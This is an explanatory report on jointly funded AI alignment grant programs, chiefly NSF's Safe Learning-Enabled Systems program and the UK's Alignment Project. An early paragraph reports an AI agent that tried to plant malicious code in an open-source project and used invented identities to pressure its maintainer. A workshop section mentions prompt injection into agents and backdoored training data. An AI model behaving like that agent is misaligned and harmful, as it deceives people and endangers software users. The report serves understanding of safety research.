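# Joint government, philanthropy and industry funds for alignment research

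## What a joint fund for alignment research is, and who pays into one

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are very capable. A joint fund for alignment research is a grant program in which at least two of three sectors (government, philanthropy and industry) provide money or compute, or have a formal say in the agenda. Such funds are new. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened one in 2023 with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. AI companies and foundations set up the AI Safety Fund the same year, and the UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025. Two others are AI Forge, for which two US agencies drew up an agenda with AI companies, and a 2026 joint call on the safety of interacting AI agents. Each funder may want a say in which questions the fund accepts, who may apply and who picks the winners,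 so a change of funders can change what researchers study.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". In July 2026, its testers saw a clear failure of alignment after giving a security puzzle to several AI agents, which are models that work through a task alone over many steps. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The agent did this to finish the puzzle, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

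AISI thinks that today's methods of training and control will probably not be enough for more powerful systems, and that progress will need people from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. Many of those people work in universities and depend on grants.

### The bodies that recur

NSF is the main US federal agency for basic research across the sciences. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it was turning its programs into funds that several donors can join. It has directed more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with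 Coefficient Giving, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. A funding call that names both therefore has, in practice, one philanthropic partner.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy all back the Alignment Project. ARIA is a British public body that pays for high-risk research. Schmidt Sciences is the science philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Renaissance Philanthropy is a US nonprofit that designs research funds and runs them for donors.

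### How a grant works, and where a funder can steer it

A joint grant program begins with an agreement among its funders. NSF works through four stages with a prospective partner. The two sides look for a shared interest, sign a short memorandum of intent once they have a topic, and then design the program's focus together. A management plan records who does what, including how involved the partner wants to be with proposals and grant-holders. NSF then announces the program and runs it. According to UIDP, a membership body for universities and companies that do research together, companies can also join the discussion of scientific scope. Funders can greatly influence research when they set the scope, because a subject they leave out never reaches a reviewer, and outsiders rarely learn that anyone considered it.

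The first public step is the call, a published document that invites proposals. It sets the scope (which research subjects the fund accepts and excludes), who may apply, and how reviewers will judge proposals. Eligibility rules also affect which research gets funded, because a fund closed to companies or foreign universities misses the work they do best.

The host agency is the body that runs the call, the review and the contracts, whoever pays. When NSF is the host, a program officer reads each proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts chosen by the officer. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for NSF's AI safety program, sets out the procedure: the experts rate the proposal's intellectual merit and its likely benefit to society, the officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation, a division director acts on it, and a separate grants officer commits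 the money. A co-funder could in principle take part in several of these steps by suggesting reviewers, scoring proposals or vetoing some of them. A funder's control rights are its formal powers to write the scope, see proposals, score them, veto them or choose among them.

An award sets the budget and conditions, and it can give the funder influence over the work while it is under way. AISI normally pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, so a project that stalls can lose its income. NSF asks for annual reports, a final report within 120 days of the grant's end, and a public summary. The final report comes too late to change the project, but it helps the funder decide which lines of work to support in the next call.

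### Three ways to pool

In the simplest arrangement, a donor gives money to an agency, which awards it through its ordinary grant process. Open Philanthropy did this when it recommended $5 million for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF made the award decisions, and the donors could only observe the review. The donor benefits from the agency's reviewers and its reach into universities but doesn't choose the projects, although it may have helped write the call for proposals.

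Several funders can instead choose from one pool of applications, so researchers apply only once. In the Alignment Project, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Funders can also set different conditions. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR passes on up to $1 million from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, for Canadian research only (CIFAR, 2025). Only certain funders accept applications from for-profit companies, including start-ups, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The headline total of such a fund is therefore more than any one applicant can compete for.

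NSF and Amazon had earlier combined elements of the two arrangements in a program on fairness in AI, for which researchers answered a single call for proposals. The program was worth $7.6 million in 2021, and each jointly funded project received two separate awards, one from NSF and one directly from Amazon, according to UIDP's *Industry Government Joint Solicitations* (2022).

Contributors can also give things other than money, such as compute credits, which are prepaid use of a company's cloud computers or AI models. At the launch of the Alignment Project, the UK government announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, along with venture capital for start-ups. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) contributes its researchers' time. One of its researchers works with each shortlisted applicant on the full proposal, and AISI also offers grant-holders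 an expert "to bounce ideas off" during the project. This helps applicants, particularly newcomers to the field, but it also means that a funder's employee can influence them while they are still deciding what to study. AISI keeps these advisers off the panel that assesses the finished proposals, which addresses favouritism in the final choice but doesn't reduce the advisers' influence on the proposals themselves.

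### What each sector brings and what it wants

A government agency brings scale, reviewers and standing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* describes a September 2025 meeting between NSF officials and 32 leaders from 27 philanthropic organisations. The philanthropists valued NSF's peer review and access to researchers, and offered speed, flexibility and a greater tolerance for risk. Partnerships also let an agency do more with its budget. NSF's *TIP overview for Industry Partnership Summit* (2023) lists extra resources, shared risk and a faster timetable among the attractions of a partnership.

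Foundation boards hesitate to commit money alongside a federal contribution that Congress may not renew. They also tend to measure results over two or three years, while an NSF investment can run for a decade or more. The summit report adds that both sides are used to receiving proposals, so each waits for the other to make one.

Companies bring cash, computing power and technical staff. The benefits NSF lists for its industry partners would suit any technology firm: contact with academic researchers, a supply of trained workers, a quicker path from lab to market, and use of the intellectual property from joint projects. A company that builds AI models has a further interest in alignment research, because the findings may concern its own products and may influence how governments regulate them.

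### The 2015 grant round

Until the early 2020s, nearly all the money for alignment research was private. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit then staffed by volunteers, ran the first grant competition aimed at mainstream academics, after Elon Musk pledged FLI $10 million. Nearly 300 applicants entered. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million for work ranging from learning human preferences by observation to the control of autonomous weapons. Musk's gift covered $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff read the first-round applications and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded.

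Both donors were private, so the round falls outside the definition of a joint fund, but it was an early case of pooling. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's money had to be paid out in equal parts over three years, which made it nearly impossible to spend the whole sum if any winner wanted a shorter grant. Open Philanthropy's contribution removed this problem. Its representatives also attended the meeting where the panel decided the awards, and they focused on the proposals whose success depended on the size of Open Philanthropy's contribution.

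FLI, the host, shared every proposal with Open Philanthropy, the second donor. But FLI was also asking Open Philanthropy for money, so it had a reason to present the applications in a good light. Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate had implied.

The terms of the field's first competition may also have affected which research it funded. FLI advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that such small sums helped drive away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that this was part of the reason the winners included rather little deep learning, the technique that nearly every leading AI system now uses. It had no chance to ask the people who withdrew, so this remains a guess.

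A contribution's additionality is the amount of research that would not have happened without it. Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that this round would have funded the extra projects without its grant, but fairly likely that some of the round's winners would have found money elsewhere.

### The 2022 argument over NSF money

By January 2022 some people in the field thought private donors had more money for alignment research than they could spend well. Much of this money came from the effective altruism movement. That month Murphy (2022), in *Action*, a post on an effective altruism forum, asked readers to help bring in government funding. NSF had invited suggestions for what its Convergence Accelerator program should fund in 2023, and Murphy wanted coordinated replies in favour of AI safety.

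The post quoted Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher who wrote that a similar campaign had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, and that $9 million in federal funding followed, some of it for her own research. She expected an NSF program to draw new people into the subject, who might stay after the grants ran out. Even a failed attempt might persuade NSF's program managers to take AI safety seriously. Other supporters cared more about the subject's standing than the amount of money, since an NSF grant signals to universities and the rest of government that a subject is respectable.

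The sceptics thought the money would go to the wrong work. A commenter under the name Larks predicted that NSF's reviewers would have prestigious qualifications but a shallow understanding of the problem. Larks expected the winners to be largely established academics in nearby fields who would dilute the field by relabelling their existing research as safety. Larks granted that NSF support could raise the field's prestige, but doubted that the sums mattered, because the accelerator program was worth $12.5 million in an agency budget of about $8.5 billion, and private funders could cover far more than that if good proposals existed.

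Habryka, who ran the related site LessWrong, went further and called NSF's involvement probably harmful on balance. He believed that everyone he knew who had accepted government grants had regretted it, because the money distorted their research. He also thought that funders like NSF had derailed nanotechnology. He called this a "very very rough outline" and named none of the grant-holders, so it is hard to give his argument much weight.

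Murphy accepted that NSF would waste some of the money but thought the good research was worth it. He also proposed narrowing the scope to reduce the waste. If respondents asked NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, applicants would have less room to relabel unrelated work.

The two sides also disagreed about how long private money would stay plentiful. Murphy warned that the surplus could end quickly if more researchers entered the field. Larks replied that if the big donors withdrew, they would probably have found good arguments for doing so. In November 2022 the field lost one of its largest new donors when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, for reasons unrelated to arguments about AI. The worry about dilution was harder to settle on a forum because it depended on what NSF would fund. NSF did not issue a call for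 AI safety research until February 2023, when it opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with Open Philanthropy as a partner.

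## The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

NSF published the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems on 27 February 2023, after a year of negotiation, according to one participant. The call came from three divisions of NSF's computing directorate, not from the Convergence Accelerator, the program Murphy had asked forum readers to lobby. NSF planned to spend $10 million on proposals due in May 2023 and another $10 million on proposals due in January 2024.

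The $5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended would be a quarter of that budget if Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave nothing more. The same participant called Open Philanthropy's support essential to creating the program, though NSF might have funded some of the research anyway.

### Project sizes and the proposal template

NSF offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 for up to three years and Synergy grants of $800,001 to $1.5 million for up to four years. For each deadline, it expected to fund up to five Foundation projects and up to four Synergy projects, which would total $10 million at the maximum budgets. An investigator could join only one proposal per deadline and hold no more than two awards over the life of the program. Only US universities and certain US nonprofits could apply.

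Every proposal had to contain four labelled sections, or NSF would return it without review. Under "Components", applicants described the parts of the system that learn from data and explained why they suited the task. Under "Rationale", they defined safety for the whole system in plain language, precisely enough to be measured or proved. In the "Safety Plan", they listed the conditions under which the system would be safe and the techniques for checking how safe it was. Under "Validation", they described how they would test those techniques through simulation and prototypes. Synergy projects also had to include experiments on a real system.

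A warehouse robot might use a neural network to spot people. Its designers could promise that it never moves faster than walking pace within two metres of a person, state an error rate, and assume a certain level of lighting. They could then test the promise in simulation and in a real warehouse. A chatbot is harder to fit into this template, because users can type anything and people disagree about which answers are harmful. But researchers who study language models do have the advantage that they can download a real system to experiment on, while roboticists have to build or buy one.

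### What counted as safety research

NSF defined a learning-enabled system as any system that contains machine learning components. Most of its examples came from areas such as medicine, criminal justice, finance and self-driving vehicles. But the definition also covered "foundational" systems that others adapt for many purposes, which would include the large language models behind chatbots.

NSF required end-to-end safety guarantees that covered the whole system. A pedestrian detector with a known error rate doesn't make a car safe if the braking software reacts badly to false alarms. NSF accepted that it may be impossible to verify a system for every input. Researchers could instead use systematically generated data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic) operating environments", as long as they supported their claims with rigorous analysis and either experiments or mathematical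 proof.

Parts of the call come close to the central concerns of alignment research. NSF's list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for leaving no visible dirt might learn to sweep the dirt under a rug. An ordinary performance test could miss the problem because the robot would score well on the measure its designers chose. NSF also thought that safety may sometimes require researchers to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find behaviour that they could not discover by testing its outputs. This allowed for interpretability research as one option among many, whereas Murphy had wanted an NSF program confined to it.

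NSF ruled out proposals that would make a system safer only by raising its performance on standard measures such as accuracy. For example, a better image classifier would not qualify just because it might prevent some car crashes. The rule partly addressed sceptics' fear that applicants would relabel ordinary machine learning as safety research. The text did not exclude all work that speeds up AI progress, although some early readers thought it did. A method for understanding how a model works could qualify even if developers also used it to build more powerful models.

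NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, such as work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The remaining eligible research was mostly about accidents, which are unintended failures caused by unfamiliar conditions or a wrong objective.

### What the donors could see and do

As observers of NSF's review, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could see the proposals, summaries of panel discussions, and reviews with the reviewers' names removed. NSF would also send them information from the funded projects' annual and final reports. Employees of either organization could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

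These control rights were weak, but the information had some value. A donor that has read the proposals knows which American teams want to work on the subject and what expert reviewers think of them, and could later fund a team itself if NSF turned it down.

If the donors influenced the choice of subjects, they probably did so earlier, during the negotiation over the call. NSF described the program as building on the "joint goals" of all three bodies but did not attribute particular passages to any of them. The line about unintended objectives resembles the AI risk writing that Open Philanthropy had supported. The insistence on precise specifications resembles formal methods, a long-established field of computer science that uses mathematics to prove that a system meets its specification. These resemblances are only suggestive, since NSF's own program officers could have written both passages.

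### The first 11 projects

NSF chose 11 projects worth $10.9 million from the first deadline, slightly more projects and more money than it had planned. When it announced them, it described the program's aim as covering "autonomous and generative AI technologies", although it had mentioned neither when it stated the aim in the call.

Six of the projects concern robots, vehicles or other autonomous machines. Princeton University is designing a supervisor that monitors a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when necessary. The University of Virginia searches for rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail, then improves the software to prevent those failures. A team from Illinois and South Carolina aims to help autonomous systems adapt safely to unfamiliar obstacles.

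The University of Pennsylvania is involved in two of the six projects. One aims to provide precise safety guarantees for robots that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The other, with the University of California, Berkeley, studies how learning robots can balance the need to explore their surroundings against the danger of doing so. Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that the team planned to test its methods on a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. The sixth project, at Nebraska and Augusta, develops safety checks for autonomous vehicles.

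Virginia Tech and Berkeley work mainly on power grids, where they plan to test how learning systems cope with rare events. Two further projects develop general methods. One, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, aims to make models detect when they receive data unlike anything in their training. The other, at Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State, uses a form of reinforcement learning that predicts the full range of possible rewards, because a system that predicts only the average can overlook a small chance of disaster.

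Only two of the 11 projects are about generative models. Harvard University is looking for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Illinois are developing algorithms to assess and enforce the safety of models that produce output as a sequence, as language models do. NSF's summary of this project is the only one of the 11 that mentions aligning AI with human values.

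The scope seems to have affected which projects NSF funded. At least six of the summaries are about rare, uncertain or unfamiliar conditions, which the call had stressed. Interpretability was less well represented, as none of the summaries describes reverse-engineering a model's internal logic.

### The second round

The best guide to the second round is the schedule of a February 2025 investigators' meeting hosted by the ASSET Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The center's page, *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 short talks by people with grants from the program. Nine of the talks describe projects that were not in NSF's first announcement, which matches the nine awards NSF had planned. Grant records and university announcements confirm six of these projects. The other three, at Oregon State, Southern California and Ohio State, are inferred from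 the list of talks. The true number could be higher, because some funded teams, such as Princeton's from the first round, aren't on the list.

Five of the nine again concern robots and vehicles:

- Purdue University tests and repairs the software of self-driving cars.
- The University of New Hampshire is working on robots that learn from human demonstrations how to help older people at home. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* gives the award as $1,499,417, which is $583 below the limit for a Synergy project.
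- Cornell and Georgia Tech combine two ways of controlling a machine, one based on a mathematical model of how it moves and the other learned without such a model. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, on a website for researchers who study machines run by software, describes the result as a basis for future autonomous systems.
- Lindemann (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, considers networks of machines that learn, such as vehicles on a road or robots in a warehouse.
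- Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *No Bad Surprises*, start from cases such as a self-driving car that swerves dangerously to avoid traffic cones. They blame some of these surprises on a mismatch between the social and ethical norms a machine follows and the ones its designers expect, and they are building a design process to reduce it.

The project closest to alignment research in its stated aims is at the University of Utah. Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, presents it as work on the alignment problem. A system that infers what people want from their feedback may infer wrongly, and may then perform very well by the wrong standard. Brown wants to put a probabilistic bound on how well the system does despite this uncertainty. The project will also develop "unit tests" for alignment, modelled on the short tests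 that programmers run on individual pieces of code, and ways for a system to act sensibly while unsure of the goal. Brown reports an award of $439,425 over three years, which is small for such ambitious aims.

The University of Illinois has two projects. One is on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as payments between bank accounts. Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, reports an award of $800,000, the limit for a Foundation project. The researchers want these networks to keep working when the training data contains errors or when conditions change after training. Tong and He (2025), in *NetSafe*, define safety as assured performance despite such hazards, ideally with a proof.

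The other Illinois project, the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, gives the example of a large language model whose false answers to patients lead to a wrong diagnosis. Part of the team's work, described in Zhao's (2025) *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching*, builds on task vectors. A researcher trains a copy of a model with parameters θ₀ on task i, which gives new parameters θᵢ. The task vector is the difference, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. Adding a weighted average of several task vectors to the original parameters, θ₀ + Σαᵢτᵢ, gives one model that can do several tasks. Zhao looks for the sparse parts of each vector that matter and stitches those together. This could help researchers make targeted changes to a model, but combining skills in one model is also useful to developers who aren't working on safety.

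The last of the nine projects examines automated decisions about people. In *Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem*, Xueru Zhang (2025) describes a feedback loop in which an algorithm's decisions change how people behave, and their behaviour supplies the data for the next algorithm. For example, people who want to qualify for welfare payments may alter what they report.

| System studied | First round | Second round | Total |
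|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Generative models | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Power grids | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| General learning methods | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Automated decisions about people | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All projects | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The categories involve some judgement. Utah's methods, classed here as general learning methods, would also suit robots. Even so, the program clearly put far more effort into robots and other moving machines than into language models. This did not change in the second round, whose deadline came more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

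The proposal template probably contributed, since a robotics team can define safety precisely much more easily than a chatbot team can. But roboticists may have submitted more proposals, or better ones, and reviewers may have preferred work from fields they knew. NSF doesn't publish the proposals it declines, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

In 2022, Larks predicted that NSF's money would go largely to established academics in nearby fields, and it mostly did. It is less clear whether those academics diluted the field. Much of their research fits the call closely, and guaranteeing that a delivery robot will not hit anyone is real safety research, but this work has less to do with very capable AI systems than some supporters of the program had hoped.

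NSF required grant-holders to acknowledge the philanthropic partners in their reports or publications. The abstract of Augusta University's first-round award, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, credits a partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy, while the abstracts of the second-round awards at Purdue and Georgia Tech mention only NSF. NSF may have used the donors' $5 million in the first round or assigned it to certain projects, but three abstracts are too few to tell.

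### Early results

The Nebraska and Augusta project aims to determine whether a self-driving system meets a safety requirement and, where that is uncertain, how likely it is to do so. The researchers first created a language for writing the requirements, called probabilistic star temporal logic. Temporal logic expresses statements about events over time, such as "the car stays in its lane until the road ahead is clear". A star is a compact mathematical description of a set of states that a system could be in, and a probabilistic star also records how likely those states are. A checking program can therefore determine whether a requirement holds or give the probability that it does. The researchers plan to apply this method to individual neural networks, then to systems of several interacting learned components, and to test it on small self-driving cars.

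The language existed by the February 2025 meeting, where Dung Hoang Tran of Nebraska presented it as a way to verify how learning-enabled systems behave over time. The probabilities from such methods depend on assumptions about the inputs a system will encounter. For example, the calculated chance that a car trained in dry weather will stay in its lane may mean very little in snow.

A self-driving car runs several software modules in sequence to perceive its surroundings, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and control the car. Each module may work well alone, but the combination can still cause a crash. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* sets out Purdue's plan to find and repair such faults. The researchers describe traffic situations in a specialised programming language, which separates the general situation from details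 such as the exact position of each car. A search program then tries many variations to find those that end in a collision. Finally, the researchers trace each collision to the module that caused it and repair the fault. The team intends to check the repairs in simulation and on physical vehicles.

The work published so far concerns the start of this process. In *Testing and Debugging Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles in Near-Collision Traffic Scenarios*, Tianyi Zhang (2025) refers to a 2025 paper with Tu on generating traffic scenarios and shows a scenario in which cars leave a highway. Zhang also reports shrinking driving recordings by 34% to 77%, but this result seems to come from a 2022 paper, published two years before the grant began.

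At the meeting, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard gave a talk on why strong watermarking is impossible for generative models. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets someone check whether a machine produced it, and a strong watermark is one that an attacker can't remove without spoiling the text or image. If strong watermarking is impossible, governments and companies can't rely on watermarks alone to identify AI-generated content that someone is determined to disguise.

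This result seems inconsistent with NSF's exclusion of research on adversaries, as does an example from the Illinois project on graph neural networks, in which fraudsters change their behaviour to evade a detector. NSF seems to have applied the exclusion loosely, perhaps because unfamiliar and hostile environments can cause much the same problem for a system.

### The 2025 workshop

The meeting was also a workshop on the future of the subject. Its organiser, Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, brought the program's investigators together with other researchers to broaden the program's scope. Most of the investigators had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (machines run by software), according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). So he also invited specialists in language models and the theory of machine learning.

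The workshop report traces the program's origin to the safety of autonomous systems in control and robotics, whereas Open Philanthropy recorded its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The call was broad enough for both purposes, so the balance between them depended on applicants and reviewers. Most of the winners came from the fields that the workshop report describes.

Participants could not agree on one definition of safety, so they sorted the proposed definitions into three groups. The first concerns the state of a system, such as a rule that a drone never hits the ceiling. The second concerns a system's resistance to attack, and the third concerns people's ability to understand and trust it. A model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe under the third kind of definition. Participants agreed that the harm from any failure depends on the setting. For example,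 a robot that spills water in a laboratory is a nuisance, but the same spill could cause an injury in the home of someone who needs care.

The disagreement matters because the program required every applicant to define safety precisely. Formal verification can prove, for example, that a small change to an input will not change a neural network's output. A standard benchmark for such proofs is a family of networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Formal verification is hard to apply to large models and to requirements that cannot be expressed mathematically, such as a ban on misleading medical advice. Statistical methods work on larger systems but can miss rare failures, which may matter most. Some participants also worried that designing a system around worst-case assumptions could make it too cautious and therefore less safe, as when a car causes a crash by braking hard for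 every shadow.

One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded two years earlier. It was particularly interested in AI agents and robots that use language models. An attacker might slip instructions into material an agent reads, or tamper with training data so that a robot misbehaves when it receives a secret signal. The group thought researchers had neglected training-data tampering in robots and in models that use software tools. It also asked how groups of agents could avoid being misled by one faulty member, and whether models that reason at length before answering are easier or harder to attack.

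The group returned to interpretability as a possible defence. If researchers know which internal circuits produce harmful behaviour, they may be able to predict which inputs will activate those circuits. The group pointed out that attackers could use the same knowledge, and that many interpretability studies still dealt with toy examples.

The four groups discussed how to define safety, design for it, analyse it and defend it against attack. None focused mainly on systems that skilfully pursue goals their designers did not intend, although that problem bears on all four topics and NSF had named it in its call.

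The workshop report argues that safety suits government-funded academic research because companies struggle to profit from it and so give it lower priority. This argument has some merit, especially for slow theoretical work that no single company could keep to itself. But the participants included many academics who would benefit from another program, and the report doesn't compare what companies and universities spend.

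### After the second round

NSF cancelled many grants in 2025, and it is unclear whether any of these projects were among them. Some of the first-round projects appear to have kept their funding. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists a $750,000 project as active until September 2027. Augusta University listed its $270,913 share of the project with Nebraska as active until the end of November 2026. FindGrants, a commercial site that collects grant notices, shows a newer NSF award number with the same abstract and a date in July 2027, so part of that project may be continuing under a new grant. But university listings can be out of date, and they cover only a few of the 20 projects.

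The researchers on the Illinois language-model project described safety as a long-term subject and planned to ask NSF for further support when their first grant ended. They would have to apply through another program, because NSF has archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems without naming a successor.

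## The UK's Alignment Project: its money, funders and selection process

The Alignment Project has 16 named backers and a budget that grew during the first round, whereas NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program had one philanthropic partner and a budget announced at the start. AISI, the host agency, had already run two smaller grant programs. The more recent, the Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 and offered universities and nonprofits between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. It had a two-stage application, provided AISI advisers to shortlisted teams and paid grants monthly in arrears. The Alignment Project kept this procedure but raised the usual maximum to £1 million, admitted companies and brought in other funders.

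### How the fund grew

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million and ten backers, including AISI itself. In the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), ministers invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture capital.

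The fund was large for the field. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared it with the spending of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder and Transformer's main backer. By Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The new fund was worth about $20 million, though AISI expected to spread the money over projects lasting up to two years. The fund was also much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a separate £59 million program run by ARIA, one of the fund's backers.

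Six more backers had joined by February 2026. That month, ministers announced the first grants at the AI Impact Summit in India and put the total at £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. That is nearly half of the £12 million increase and about a fifth of the new total.

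In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (2026), OpenAI put its contribution at $7.5 million and named Renaissance Philanthropy as a partner in administering it. OpenAI wanted to support exploratory work in which AI companies have no particular advantage, including research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling. It chose AISI partly because AISI already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI said its money did not influence the selection process but let AISI fund more of those proposals in the current round.

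The timing partly supports this. OpenAI was not among the funders when AISI published the call, and a company that joins after the deadline can't change who applied. The fund's rules allow each funder to score applications, so OpenAI could still have chosen which of the reviewed proposals to pay for, but its statement suggests that it didn't.

### Who gave what

The fund has backers from government, philanthropy and industry, along with venture capital firms. Coefficient Giving, which partnered with NSF under its old name, is not among the named backers.

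| Sector | Backer | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | AISI | July 2025 | Runs the fund and provides researchers' time; cash not disclosed |
| Government | Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million |
| Government | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | July 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Government | ARIA | July 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Government | Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
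| Industry | Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud credits |
| Industry | Anthropic | July 2025 | Compute, according to press reports; value not disclosed |
| Industry | OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Industry | Microsoft | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Philanthropy | Schmidt Sciences | July 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Philanthropy | Halcyon Futures | July 2025 | Not disclosed |
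| Philanthropy | Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps administer OpenAI's grant; any money of its own not disclosed |
| Philanthropy | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
| Venture capital | Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | Not disclosed |
| Venture capital | Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | Not disclosed |

The table has 15 rows for 16 backers because it lists the two Canadian bodies in one row. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is separate from the AI Safety Fund.

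The only published cash contributions are from OpenAI and Canada, and they total a little over £6 million, less than a quarter of the £27 million fund. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the fund is British public money, or whether companies gave more in total than governments.

Canada's contribution is the easiest to trace. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that CIFAR chose four Canadian projects and will give each C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, so the rest of CIFAR's C$1 million would extend only about two of the projects. CIFAR counts the four among the 16 projects in its own AI safety program. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta where two of the winners work, also describes the money as coming from CIFAR's program. A backer therefore spends at least some of the £27 million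 through its own program and on its own country's researchers, under the Alignment Project's name.

Other backers may have offered mainly coordination. The head of the engineering and physical sciences council at UKRI, Britain's largest public funder of research, welcomed the launch as a chance to coordinate with AISI. ARIA's representative looked forward to partnering on mathematically rigorous assurances for AI, the subject of its Safeguarded AI programme. Neither mentioned a sum in the launch announcement. The two bodies may have given money, agreed to share expertise, or agreed to avoid duplicating each other's grants.

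Anthropic's role is also unclear. At the launch, Transformer and Computer Weekly reported that Anthropic and Amazon would provide computing resources, but the government's announcement named only Amazon as providing them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's home page, offers credits for AI models as well as cloud computing. As a model developer, Anthropic could supply the model credits, but AISI doesn't name the provider.

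### What the £27 million covers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has not made clear whether the £27 million total includes compute credits. Before the first deadline, it told applicants that it had £15 million for successful proposals, which sounds like cash. The launch announcement also listed the Amazon credits separately from the grants. But in February 2026 AISI described the £27 million as support for people, time, compute and collaboration. "Compute" could mean donated credits or the cloud computing that researchers may buy with their grants. If the total includes the full £5 million in Amazon credits, the cash comes to at most £22 million.

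AISI offered grants to nonprofits and universities, while companies could receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business. The announcements don't include an amount for this investment. In February the government described the fund as a combination of grants, computing and mentorship, without mentioning venture capital.

Official accounts also differ on how much of the money AISI has committed. In February, AISI and the government described £27 million as "available". By August 2026 the fund's home page stated that the first round had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. A second round would need new money if AISI awarded all of it, but some could be left over if £27 million was only the amount available. The later wording may be a loose summary of the earlier one. The sizes of the individual grants would settle the question, but AISI's announcement of the winners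 doesn't give them.

### The expression of interest

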